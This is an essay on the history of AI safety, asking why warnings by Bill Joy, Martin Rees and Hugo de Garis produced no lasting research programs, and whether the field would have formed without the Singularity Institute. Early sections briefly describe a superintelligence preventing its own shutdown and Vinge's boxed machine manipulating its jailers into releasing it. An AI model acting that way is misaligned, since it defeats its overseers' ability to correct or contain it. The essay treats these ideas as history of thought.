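# Why early outside warnings about AI produced no lasting research programs, and whether an AI safety field would have formed anyway

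## Who warned about AI early, and what counts as a research program?

AI safety is the work of researchers, organisations and funders trying to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. As an organised field it dates from the 2000s at the earliest, although scientists had speculated about dangerous machines for half a century before that. Around 2000, several well-known people warned a wide public that intelligent machines might endanger humanity, but none of them built a lasting research program on keeping such machines safe. The Singularity Institute, a small and obscure American non-profit, worked on the problem for two decades. People who know this history disagree about why this happened and whether the field would exist today without the Institute.

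### The ideas behind the warnings

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) points out that he deliberately left open how anyone would build one. It defines an AI system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Put simply, aligning a system means making it pursue what its designers or users intend. Misalignment in a weak system is a nuisance because the owner can notice it and switch the system off, but a misaligned superintelligence might anticipate the shutdown and prevent it.

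In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the argument that later writers kept returning to. If a machine could surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever, it could also design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

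That condition is an early form of the alignment problem, but Good discussed it only briefly. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He proposed research towards a theory of how the brain works, to help build such a machine.

The mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He complained that Good had captured the essence of runaway machine intelligence without pursuing its most disturbing consequences. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He called this event the "singularity", a point beyond which our existing models of the world have to be thrown away, and considered human extinction one possible result.

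Vinge then considered possible remedies. One was to lock the machine up and let out only its advice. He asked the reader to imagine being the prisoner, with jailers who think a million times more slowly. An hour for the jailers would be more than a century for the prisoner, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find some "helpful advice" that led to his release. Another remedy was to build rules into the machine's mind, as Isaac Asimov had done in his robot stories. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than machines without them, so competition would favour the dangerous kind. He thought prohibition would fail for a similar reason, because the economic and military advantages of automation are so great that a country with a ban merely ensures that somebody else gets there first.

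He did suggest projects, such as programs that pair human intuition with machine search, but these were meant to reach superhuman intelligence by enhancing people rather than to make a machine of Good's kind safe.

### The people who warned, and the people who stayed

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, reached a far larger audience than Vinge. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay in the April issue of *Wired*, described how a chance conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar had set him worrying. He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology share a danger that nuclear weapons lack. The products of these technologies can copy themselves, and a small group with the right knowledge could set them loose without large facilities or rare materials. His remedy was relinquishment, which meant not developing technologies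 that are too dangerous. Vinge had dismissed that remedy seven years earlier. Joy answered that kind of pessimism by pointing out that the United States had abandoned biological weapons unilaterally, and that treaties followed.

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Century* in 2003. Crispin Tickell's review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, quotes the book's best-known estimate, that the odds of present civilisation surviving the century are "no better than 50-50". AI was only one of the dangers Rees listed. *End of the world?*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, mentions superintelligent computers alongside engineered pathogens and runaway nanomachines. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, a summary of his case in a university newspaper, Rees (2003) wrote about engineered viruses and lone fanatics but did not name intelligent machines as a hazard.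 Burden et al. note that in the book itself he placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the "visionary fringe". Counting him as someone who warned about AI in particular is a little generous.

Hugo de Garis, a researcher who tried to build artificial brains, is a clearer case. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted a terrible war between people who want to create godlike machines and people determined to stop them. Joy, Rees and de Garis gave outside warnings, in the sense that none of them belonged to the circle around the Singularity Institute.

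The machine ethicists gave fewer warnings. They studied how to enable machines to make morally acceptable decisions. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the writer Mitchell Waldrop introduced the term "machine ethics" in 1987, a 2005 symposium defined the field, and Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen published the book *Moral Machines* in 2008.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on 27 July 2000, less than four months after Joy's essay appeared. Joy wanted people to leave the technology alone, but the Institute's founders wanted to build it themselves. According to Timelines Wiki, their stated purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence designed to remain beneficial to humans.

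### Five tests of a research program

A research program is work on a stated problem that other people can take up. It is a smaller thing than a field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, use "field" for any recognisably cohesive community of researchers who inquire into a subject, and such a community may contain several programs, or quarrel over which ones belong. Five tests separate a program from a warning:

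1. There is a problem that another person could work on. "Machines may replace us" is a forecast. "Design a machine that will not resist being switched off" is a problem.
2. There is a method, or at least a list of open questions, so that a newcomer knows where to begin.
3. Some people earn their living by doing the work.
4. Later results build on earlier ones.
5. The work lasts ten years, or continues past its founder's first effort.

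These tests do not measure truth or usefulness. Astrologers, for example, could claim to pass at least four of them. The tests also do not measure influence, since a single essay may change more minds than a decade of technical reports.

Joy's essay illustrates how little a warning's fame has to do with whether it provides a research program. In July 2000 Sid Karin (2000), who directed a national supercomputing partnership, reported that the article was "getting a lot of buzz" and that Joy had repeated his concerns on CNN. But even if every danger in the essay is real, it gave researchers no problem to solve about making a capable machine safe, because relinquishment means not having the machine. The nearest thing to a research problem in the essay is verification, or how inspectors could confirm that companies had really stopped. Joy admitted that this would be difficult for commercial technologies,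 and he offered no method beyond an analogy with arms-control treaties and a code of conduct for scientists. A solution would have helped to prevent advanced AI rather than make it safe.

There was no staff either, and Joy described his continuing job as improving the reliability of software. His next steps were further discussion. He had raised the issues at two Aspen Institute events and had proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take them up with the Pugwash Conferences, the arms-control meetings that began in 1957. These steps were reasonable for someone who wanted to change policy, but they gave other researchers no results to extend and no project that could have lasted ten years.

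Acquaintances kept telling Joy that experts had already written about these dangers. He replied that "Knowing is not a rationale for not acting," and by acting he meant restraint.

### Did a few founders make the field?

There are two accounts of where AI safety came from. On the founder account, a handful of people created the field, and without them it would have formed much later or never. On the convergence account, many people were arriving at the same concern, and the founders merely got there early.

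Several published sources trace the field to a few founders. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that it "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". IAI's speaker page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, credits him with founding it. Penguin, which publishes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls Yudkowsky, a co-author of the book, "the founder of the field of AI alignment research" on one edition's page and "a founding researcher" on another's. None of this is strong evidence, because publishers and event organisers write biographies to sell books and tickets, and Roytburg and Miller's sentence is background in a study of something else. More importantly, knowing who founded the field does not settle whether others would have founded it without them.

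The convergence account has a long line of earlier thinkers in its favor. Luke Muehlhauser compiled the timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) while running the Institute. Its modern entries start with pioneers such as Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that we should at some stage expect machines to take control. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1959, six years before his famous paper. Timelines Wiki adds the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960 and the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who in 1979 discussed the difficulty of matching a machine's goals to human ones. The most useful name on the list is Richard Posner, an American judge who discussed the risk at some length in a 2004 book. MIRI itself later described his analysis as apparently independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. If so, he reached the concern without the influence of the Institute or its close associates.

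The long line of thinkers is also a problem for the convergence account. Capable and respected people had the idea throughout the forty-nine years between Turing's remark and the founding of the Institute, but no lasting program came of it. A defender of convergence therefore needs to explain what changed, and the obvious candidate is AI itself. Burden et al. date the rise of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, to 2012, and a danger plausibly looks more worth studying once the technology has begun to work. A defender of the founder account can reply that by then the concepts, the organisations and some of the people were already in place.

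The LessWrong commenter evalu takes a position in between. In *evalu's shortform*, evalu can easily imagine a world in which people take up AI safety anyway but think about it less carefully, because they follow whatever ideas spread best and avoid conflict with their allies. On this view, the founders had more effect on the quality of the field than on whether it exists.

### Three versions of the counterfactual

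A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened without some person or event. "Without the Institute" can mean several things, so it helps to define three versions.

If Yudkowsky alone had been absent, the question would be how replaceable he was. Brian and Sabine Atkins, Bostrom, and everyone who had read Vinge would still have been there, and any of them might have started or funded something similar.

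Imagining history without the Institute means removing its staff, publications and meetings, along with the work Yudkowsky did there, but not Bostrom. He could still have founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and published *Superintelligence*, which Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised, in 2014. We would also have to estimate how much his work would have differed in that case.

Without the Institute, Bostrom, or his Oxford institute, an AI safety field would have had to come from people like Posner, the machine ethicists, Stuart Russell (a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook), or researchers at companies such as DeepMind.

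Evidence that settles one version of the counterfactual may be irrelevant to another. Suppose a professor took up the subject after reading Bostrom. He could replace the Institute in the version that removes only the Institute, but not in the version that removes Bostrom too. It is also easy to remove more than intended. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* begins from a world where Yudkowsky never talked to Bostrom, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind or Sam Altman of OpenAI, and where Russell and the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton never worried about AI. But the convergence account and the founder account disagree about whether Russell and Hinton would have worried.

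### A disputed premise

Some would say that the outside warnings and machine ethics did have lasting results. Cambridge has a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and CSER's *Sunday Times interview Martin Rees* names Rees as its co-founder. Timelines Wiki puts its launch in 2013, ten years after his book, but a late result still counts. Machine ethics is also still a subject of research.

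Whether machine ethics counts as AI safety depends on how broadly the field is defined. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for a broad definition that covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. That definition would include much of machine ethics, and the supposed failure to produce lasting research programs would look more like a change of label. The narrower definition, under which the field deals with catastrophe, does correspond to a distinct community. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties were between researchers in the same camp. However, their ethics camp is mostly researchers who study fairness and accountability, so the figure is weak evidence about machine ethicists in particular.

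The other half of the premise, that the Institute worked on safety from 2000 onwards, is also open to challenge. The Institute was founded to build an AI, and Burden et al. cannot say exactly when its emphasis shifted to the dangers. Yudkowsky considers most of what he wrote before 2002 obsolete. A strict count of the Institute's ten years might therefore start somewhat later than its founding.

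## What did Joy, Rees and de Garis do after their warnings?

After their warnings, Joy's venture-capital firm raised $200 million for defences against pandemics, Rees helped found a research centre at Cambridge, and de Garis went on building artificial brains until he retired. Of these efforts, only the Cambridge centre has included work on AI safety, and it exists partly because of a donor who had learned from Yudkowsky about the danger.

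### Joy's argument, and the remedy missing from it

Joy treated his three technologies as one problem because of self-replication. He knew the danger from twenty-five years of work on computer networking, where runaway copying can at worst bring down a machine or a network, and he feared what it would do in the physical world.

Joy feared that somebody might use genetic engineering to release a "white plague", an engineered disease that kills widely but selectively, like the one in Frank Herbert's novel of that name. Nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, might produce "gray goo", tiny machines that multiply until they have destroyed the living world. Joy also expected that by 2030 manufacturers could build computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that would be enough for an intelligent robot, and that a robot species making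 evolved copies of itself was a small step further. He took the likely outcome from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected superior robots to compete for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live.

Joy concluded that relinquishment was the only realistic option after ruling out two others, leaving Earth and building shields. Most people would be unable to leave Earth, and the dangers might follow those who did. Eric Drexler, the main populariser of nanotechnology, had proposed a shield that would work as a kind of immune system for the whole biosphere and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself, as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body. He thought shields against robots and engineered organisms would be just as dangerous.

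This list does not include designing the intelligent machine to be safe. Joy knew of the idea. He quoted Asimov's three laws of robotics in an endnote, and he reported Moravec's suggestion that governments pass laws requiring the robot industries to be "nice". But he did not ask whether engineers could make either idea work.

The way Joy grouped the technologies may explain this. An intelligent machine might have goals, which its designer could try to make good, but a virus or a nanoscale machine has none. The sensible remedies for those two are to contain them, defend against them, or never make them. Joy wanted a remedy that would fit all three technologies, so he passed over one that fits only AI.

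### The critics, and Joy's answers

Joy's essay drew its first reactions within hours of publication, according to Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000), the magazine's letters page for July. Readers later proposed conferences, set the essay as homework, and offered their time and money to help spread the word. Leslie Berlowitz, the executive officer of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, wrote that the Academy planned to organise "serious studies" of the issues. Someone might have started a research program with this support, but the readers were volunteering to publicise a danger, and Joy had no technical work to give them.

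Gregory Stock, who directed a program on medicine and technology at UCLA, complained in the same publication that the essay was "long on hand-wringing" and short on practical ways to reduce the dangers. He thought only a worldwide totalitarian government could seriously delay the technologies.

Kurzweil, whose conversation in the hotel bar had started Joy worrying, was a friendlier critic. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted that the dangers were real and noted that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible, but he thought Joy's remedy was too broad. Nanotechnology could not be cancelled, he argued, because it had no central program. It was coming out of many separate projects with different aims, as part of a trend towards miniaturisation across all of technology. He also argued that a ban would drive the work underground, leave the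 expertise solely with terrorists and other irresponsible people, and deny treatments to the sick.

Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead, in which researchers would give up particular dangerous designs and keep the rest of the field. One example was a guideline that nanotechnologists should not develop physical devices that could replicate in a natural environment. It came from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology. Another example was the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, in which a replicator has to get the instructions for copying itself from a central secure server. Whoever runs the server can stop the copying by withholding the instructions.

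This is much closer to a research problem than anything in Joy's essay. It includes a dangerous property and a design meant to remove it, and engineers can test whether the design works. But both of Kurzweil's examples concern nanotechnology. He also asked whether robots more intelligent than people would "remain reliably friendly", but he offered no design for them.

Kurzweil took comfort from the history of computer viruses. He estimated the damage they do at less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers, and he credited the defences developed in response. He admitted that computer viruses do not kill anyone, but thought this helped his case, because people would respond far more vigorously to a lethal threat. The comparison is weaker than he suggested, because programmers improved their defences over many outbreaks, while Joy was worried about replicators so destructive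 that there might be no chance to learn from the first one.

Joy replied to this line of thought in Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy* (2000). He argued that an attacker has the advantage because "defense has to be perfect". To be safe from engineered viruses, a society would have to stop every one, including those nobody had yet seen. He worried less about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody had foreseen.

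The philosopher Max More was harsher than Kurzweil. He wrote on behalf of the Extropy Institute, a think tank whose members hoped to use technology to overcome human limitations, including ageing and death. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment unworkable and unethical. He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised them medicine, wealth and military strength, and that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are much easier to detect. If only responsible countries held back, he thought, the irresponsible ones would have the technology to themselves.

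More's ethical objection was that Joy had understated how much relinquishment would sacrifice. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that a person should believe in God because belief demands little and may earn an eternal reward. Joy had likewise weighed human extinction against a sacrifice that he treated as small. More thought the sacrifice was enormous, because people would go on dying of diseases that the forbidden technologies might cure. This is a fair criticism of how Joy presented the choice, but it does not refute him. If the chance of extinction were 30 percent or higher, the estimate Joy quoted from the philosopher John Leslie, and relinquishment would reduce it, even a very large sacrifice could be worth making. More's case therefore depends mainly on his claim that relinquishment had practically no chance of success.

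He also accused Joy of ignoring earlier work. Transhumanists, he wrote, had already addressed the danger of "explosively evolving, unfriendly AI". He conceded that it had received less attention than nanotechnology, perhaps because AI seemed to recede with every step towards it, and he wanted people to think more about ways of limiting a runaway superintelligence. His own suggestion was vague. He thought people should absorb machine intelligence into themselves as it develops, so that there is no "us" and "them". So More had told Joy publicly that AI posed a problem separate from self-replication. He dated his reply 7 May 2000, less than three months before the Singularity Institute was founded.

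John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought Joy had looked only at the technology and missed the social forces that could slow it. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they recalled that futurists of the 1950s had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties had slowed nuclear power to a crawl. Something similar had happened to genetically modified crops within the previous year, as consumers boycotted them and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds.

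They considered worries about robots premature. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from building a machine with the common sense or language of a five-year-old. In 2000 this was a respectable reason not to start research on controlling superintelligent machines, but it no longer holds because AI systems later became good at learning.

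Brown and Duguid also argued that Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation, and H. G. Wells, who predicted that technology would crush society, had helped to prevent these outcomes by raising the alarm. Both men, like Joy, had thought little about how to respond, they said, but society could do that for them. Leaving the response to others is reasonable when there are people ready to act. Biologists and public health agencies, for example, could take up a warning about engineered disease. But in 2000 hardly anyone had the job of taking up Joy's warning about superintelligent machines. Joy made a similar point to Walker, saying that society lacked the institutions to make such decisions and would have to develop new ones.

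### The book that Joy withheld

For a while Joy campaigned hard. In October, Dixon (2000) reported in *Manifest Technology*, a Princeton newspaper column, that Joy had been giving talks or publishing follow-up articles at least once a week. Joy was about to lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study. Like Stock, Dixon found few practical measures in the essay beyond relinquishment.

Three years later, just after leaving Sun, Joy explained in a *Wired* interview why his essay had not proposed solutions (Reiss, 2003, *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*). When Spencer Reiss asked about his critics, Joy said that few of their objections were well considered, and that the most interesting ones were about what needed to be done. Reiss pointed out that Joy had not written about that. "If I had proposed a set of solutions, it wouldn't have been as striking," Joy answered. He had published a short list of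 suggestions in the *Washington Post* soon after the essay, and wished it had received more attention.

Joy made this admission after the fact, and it does not quite match the essay, which does propose a solution, with an inspection regime and an oath for scientists to support it. The fate of his follow-up book suggests a less calculated explanation. Joy told Reiss that he had written two manuscripts. He dropped the first, a wake-up call, because he thought people no longer needed one after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The second was "prescriptive", and he was not satisfied with the prescriptions. He said he was holding off because "You don't get two shots at something like this."

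It seems that Joy looked for solutions and found none he considered good enough. That is an honourable reason not to publish a book. But researchers routinely publish partial answers so that others can improve them, as Joy knew from experience. In Bochannek's *Oral History of Bill Joy* (2011), recorded for the Computer History Museum, he described how he and a fellow student at Berkeley had improved some Unix programs. He then offered copies on tape for $50 each and sent out hundreds. Later tapes carried a complete operating system, which spread to universities that had never been able to do serious computer research. Asked for the turning points of his career, Joy named these tapes first, because they had created a large research community.

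Joy never did anything similar with his warning, such as circulating the unsatisfactory prescriptions and asking other people to repair them. He might have replied that this would not have helped. He told Reiss that letting others contribute is fine but does not assist "the initial creative act", and he was missing the initial idea. Relinquishment was also a poor fit for his beliefs that all successful systems begin small and that a team should be no larger than a lunch table. A group that size can begin to write software or study how to control a machine, but it cannot usefully begin to relinquish a technology while everyone else carries on.

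By 2003 Joy still wanted scientists to police themselves, but he had little hope of persuading anybody. He told Reiss that it would take a "catastrophe" to make scientists accept the idea.

### Pandemics, clean energy and the disappearance of the robots

Joy became a partner at the venture-capital firm Kleiner Perkins Caufield & Byers in 2005. In February 2006 the firm announced a $200 million Pandemic and Bio Defense Fund, which it said would aim to speed up innovation in surveillance, diagnostics, vaccines and drugs over the following three years.

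Joy talked about danger differently once he had work to propose, as his description of the fund that year shows. In an interview with Huang (2006), *How much do we need to know?*, he said the firm was starting with bird flu and listed what was missing: several antiviral drugs, better surveillance, rapid diagnostics, and new kinds of vaccine that manufacturers could produce quickly. Filling those gaps would reduce the risk of a pandemic. The list gave biologists and entrepreneurs specific problems to choose from, and Joy never produced one like it for intelligent machines.

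It is hard to say how much credit Joy's essay deserves for the fund. Huang presented the fund as Joy turning his message into action, and Institutional Investor's *Pandemic fund a natural for Kleiner* repeated a newspaper's report that Joy and his partner John Doerr had been warning about poor preparation for pandemics for years. Another partner, Brook Byers, told BioWorld that the risk of bird flu had inspired the firm during its strategic planning the year before. These accounts are compatible, because Joy was already worried about engineered disease when he arrived, and bird flu gave his colleagues a reason to act, though Kleiner Perkins might have raised the money without him.

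The fund did have results. Its first investment was in BioCryst, a drug company that won emergency approval for a swine flu drug in 2009, according to Fortune's *Silicon Valley's earlier effort to stop pandemics like Ebola* (2014). Axios' *The legacy of Kleiner Perkins' 2006 pandemic fund* found several of the fund's companies working against COVID-19 fourteen years after the fund began. The fund's partners had also played a part in creating BARDA, the US government agency that was helping to pay for coronavirus tests and vaccines. When Kleiner Perkins launched the fund, Byers told BioWorld that he hoped they would only have to do this once. The firm never raised a second pandemic fund, mainly because it stopped raising small specialised funds, and all its healthcare partners eventually left.

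Meanwhile Joy stopped including intelligent robots in his account of the danger. In the 2006 interview he talked about viruses, terrorists and the publication of gene sequences, and he did not expect humanity to become extinct within the century. He looked forward to computer chips a hundred times better than those of the day, which he thought could support educational tools and become "a great force for peace". In the essay, he had written that faster chips would make a robot species possible. In 2011 he told Bochannek that the essay had been about "a small number of individuals doing terrorism".

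His later policy proposals fit this narrower concern. He told Huang that governments could replace much of the regulation of drugs and other products with insurance, so that whoever sold something dangerous would have to pay for the risk. He also wanted guilds of scientists with the power to keep some knowledge secret, such as the genetic code of the plague, according to a magazine profile that JohnHeron quoted in *Bill Joy in NYT require insurance for risky research*, a post on the Foresight Institute's website. Insurance might discourage a company from building a dangerous AI, and secrecy might slow it down, but neither would help an engineer build a safe one.

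Joy explained his choices most clearly to Bochannek. By then he was investing in renewable energy, and he called climate change a "clear and present danger" where he could work "on the solution side". He also had the money, fame and time to work on the threats in his essay, but he saw that as policy work rather than engineering. He said he was not very good at policy and found it depressing.

In the same interview, Joy complained that computer science had never accepted the need to build safe software. California has building codes for earthquakes, he said, but programmers have no equivalent. He had worked on reliability for decades, and in the essay he cited that experience as a reason to expect intelligent robots to turn out badly. The same experience might have led someone else to ask what a reliable intelligent machine would require, but Joy did not pursue that question.

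Joy has not stayed away from AI altogether. The Lifeboat Foundation's *50 Years of Advancements*, a notice for his talk on computing from 1975 to 2025 and beyond, describes him as a former investor in clean technology and as an investor in, and unpaid adviser to, an AI company. This does not prove he has changed his mind about the danger, since he also invested in biotechnology while warning about it.

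Joy's warning about AI fails all five tests. His work on pandemics does much better. It had stated problems, a list of places to start and people paid to work on them, and some of its companies were still in business when the next pandemic came. It did not become a continuing program at Kleiner Perkins, although BARDA outlasted the fund. The warning led to action on pandemics, where an industry already knew how to respond.

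### Rees and the centre at Cambridge

Rees had always worried more about biology than about machines. In *Our Final Century* he bet $1,000 that by 2020 a single case of bioterrorism or biological error would have killed a million people. The book treated superintelligent computers as a more speculative danger, which fits his doubts about Vinge and Kurzweil. His remedies mostly concerned questions of science policy, such as how far scientists should restrict dangerous research and whether anybody could enforce the restrictions, and none of this gave computer scientists a problem to work on.

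Rees did not set up a research group after the book came out. He was busy with other posts. He became Master of Trinity College, Cambridge, in 2004, and from 2005 to 2010 he was also President of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. He stayed interested in catastrophes and wrote the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, which included a chapter by Yudkowsky on the dangers of AI. So by 2008 Rees was in contact with people who took AI risk seriously, but he had still not set up a centre.

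The centre grew out of a taxi ride that the philosopher Huw Price shared with Jaan Tallinn in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011. Price was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, and Tallinn was an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype. Tallinn said that in his pessimistic moments he thought an AI accident was more likely to kill him than cancer or heart disease. Price was surprised to hear this from someone who had spent his career with computers. He knew of Rees's interest in catastrophic risks and was about to join Rees's college, Trinity. He brought Tallinn and Rees together, and in 2012 the three announced plans for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Tallinn provided the seed money.

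Tallinn had learned about the subject from Yudkowsky's essays, which he came across online a few years before the taxi ride, not from Rees's book. He found them persuasive enough to arrange to meet Yudkowsky in California, and he became a donor to the Singularity Institute. So the Institute had convinced the person who turned a conversation about AI into a funded centre.

CSER is therefore poor evidence that Rees's warning alone would have produced lasting work on AI. In the eight years between the book and the taxi ride, Rees held two of the most influential positions in British science, and he could presumably have found a donor if founding a centre had been his priority. The most obvious change was Tallinn's arrival.

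Rees's other posts may also explain the delay. He left the Royal Society presidency in 2010 and retired as Master of Trinity in 2012, so he was becoming free as the centre took shape. Perhaps he would have founded something in the 2010s anyway. His earlier writing suggests it would probably have been about pandemics, nuclear weapons and the environment, with AI perhaps a small part. Price had the energy to organise a centre and needed only a conversation to become interested in the danger, and someone other than Tallinn might have started that conversation. But Price dated his concern about AI to the taxi ride with Tallinn, and there is no sign that he was about to take up the subject without it.

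Rees, a former President of the Royal Society, made CSER respectable when a new centre with "existential risk" in its title could easily have looked eccentric. Tallinn had already been giving money to the Institute and could have given more, but the Institute could not offer him a centre at Cambridge. It is more accurate to credit CSER to both an outside warning and the circle around the Institute than to either alone.

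The centre also drew on Bostrom's side of that circle. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran CSER in its early years, had previously managed research projects at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Bostrom was one of CSER's advisers. Anyone imagining history without the Singularity Institute has to consider how Tallinn's interest would have developed. If they also remove Bostrom and his Oxford institute, they have to imagine CSER without Ó hÉigeartaigh.

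CSER became a real research organisation. Its staff study biological risks, environmental collapse and the governance of science as well as AI, and most of their AI work concerns policy and forecasting rather than the design of safe systems. In 2018 they co-wrote a widely read report on the malicious use of AI with researchers from Oxford, OpenAI and elsewhere. In 2016 Price became the first academic director of a sister organisation at Cambridge, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which had a £10 million grant to study the effects of AI. Rees remained involved, and in 2023 he co-edited *The Era of Global Risk*, the CSER volume that contains the history by Burden et al. Later that year Cambridge brought both centres together in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, where CSER continues its work.

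For AI, Rees's book on its own does no better on the five tests than Joy's essay. CSER passes the tests for paid staff and ten years' survival, and its researchers have built on one another's work. It passes the first two tests less clearly, because "existential risk" covers several different problems, and a newcomer who wanted to make an AI system safe would have found only some of the starting points at CSER.

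### De Garis and the artilect war

Unlike Joy and Rees, de Garis was trying to build the thing he warned about. He called it an "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", a machine that would surpass humans by as much as humans surpass insects. He predicted a war between "Cosmists", who would regard building artilects as humanity's destiny, and "Terrans", who would fear that an artilect might decide to exterminate the human race. He thought neither side could compromise on something so important. He expected the war late in the twenty-first century and thought the weapons of that time would kill billions of people.

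The catastrophe in the title of *The Artilect War* is a war between humans, fought before any artilect exists. De Garis also took seriously the fear that artilects would kill people, and that fear would drive his Terrans to fight. A safer machine might have calmed them, but he did not think anyone could guarantee one, and he considered the risk impossible to remove. An engineer who believed the book would therefore not have known what to do about it at work. The only options left were to choose a side or encourage public debate. De Garis called for debate and admitted he was torn between the sides, though on balance he was a Cosmist.

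The way he worked helps explain his pessimism about safe design. At a research laboratory near Kyoto in the 1990s, de Garis led a project to build an artificial brain by what he called evolutionary engineering. A computer generated many small neural circuits at random, tested how well each one did a simple task, kept the best and varied them, and repeated the process. After enough rounds, this produced a working circuit that nobody had designed and that people did not necessarily understand. De Garis planned to evolve tens of thousands of these circuits on special hardware and join them into a brain that could control a robot kitten.

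Someone who builds machines this way has little reason to think he can specify their motives in advance. That problem might have led de Garis to ask how engineers could inspect or constrain a system they had not designed, which is close to a question researchers now ask about neural networks. Instead, he accepted the lack of understanding as a consequence of building something so complex. He kept his warning separate from his research and asked technical questions only in the research.

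De Garis took that research from Japan to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels that went bankrupt in 2001, and then to Utah State University. In 2006 he moved to Wuhan University in China and later to Xiamen University, where he directed an artificial brain laboratory. Chinese grants worth several million yuan funded work on what he hoped would be the country's first artificial brain. He retired in 2010 without having produced the kind of brain he had planned.

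De Garis's brain-building work passes several of the five tests. It had a stated problem, a method and paid researchers, and it lasted well over ten years, although it depended heavily on him. His warning about the war passes none of the tests, because he never tried to turn it into research. A lack of patience or money is unlikely to be the reason, since he had both for most of two decades and used them to make machines more capable.

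Since retiring, de Garis has taught himself advanced mathematics and physics and posted long series of lectures on the internet. He still defends his forecast in essays and interviews. He still presents the choice as one between building gods and remaining human, and he has not proposed a way to make the gods safe.

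## Why did machine ethics not grow into AI safety?

Machine ethicists did the kind of technical work that Joy, Rees and de Garis left undone. From 2004 on, they wrote programs that made moral decisions, and held conferences and published books about them. But they were thinking of machines that people could supervise and correct. Their methods do not work on a machine that resists correction, and the leading machine ethicists thought such machines too remote to study.

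Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, did much to start the field. They knew Joy's essay, and in *Machine Ethics* (2007) they offered their research as a more realistic remedy than relinquishment. They wanted machines to behave acceptably towards the people who use them, which is roughly the remedy Joy had passed over.

### Machines that reason about right and wrong

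The philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of machine in 2006. An ethical-impact agent has moral consequences whatever its design, like the robot jockeys that replaced boys in Qatar's camel races. An implicit ethical agent behaves well because its designer built in the right behaviour, as with a cash machine that pays out the correct amount. An explicit ethical agent works out what to do from moral principles represented in its program. A full ethical agent makes moral judgements as an adult human does, with consciousness, intentions and free will.

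The Andersons aimed to build explicit ethical agents, machines that can justify an action by citing an ethical principle and can apply that principle in situations the designer did not foresee. They argued that a being needs consciousness and free will to deserve blame, but that a machine could do the right thing, and give an acceptable reason for it, without them.

Machine ethics took shape as a field in 2005 at a symposium of AAAI, the main American society for AI research. Anderson and Anderson (2007) reported in *The status of machine ethics* that the symposium brought together computer scientists and philosophers to clarify what the new field was and how to build an ethical machine. Most of the speakers discussed philosophy or law, and only three presented anything close to a working program.

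Some people near the field were already writing about superintelligence. Hibbard (2005) submitted a paper to the symposium, *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, that called for a political movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines. Two years earlier, Bostrom (2003) had argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that superintelligence raises ethical issues "quite distinct" from those of existing automation. Iva Smit, who co-edited the volume containing Bostrom's paper, later wrote about machine morality with Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. It is therefore unlikely that machine ethicists neglected superintelligence because they had not heard of it.

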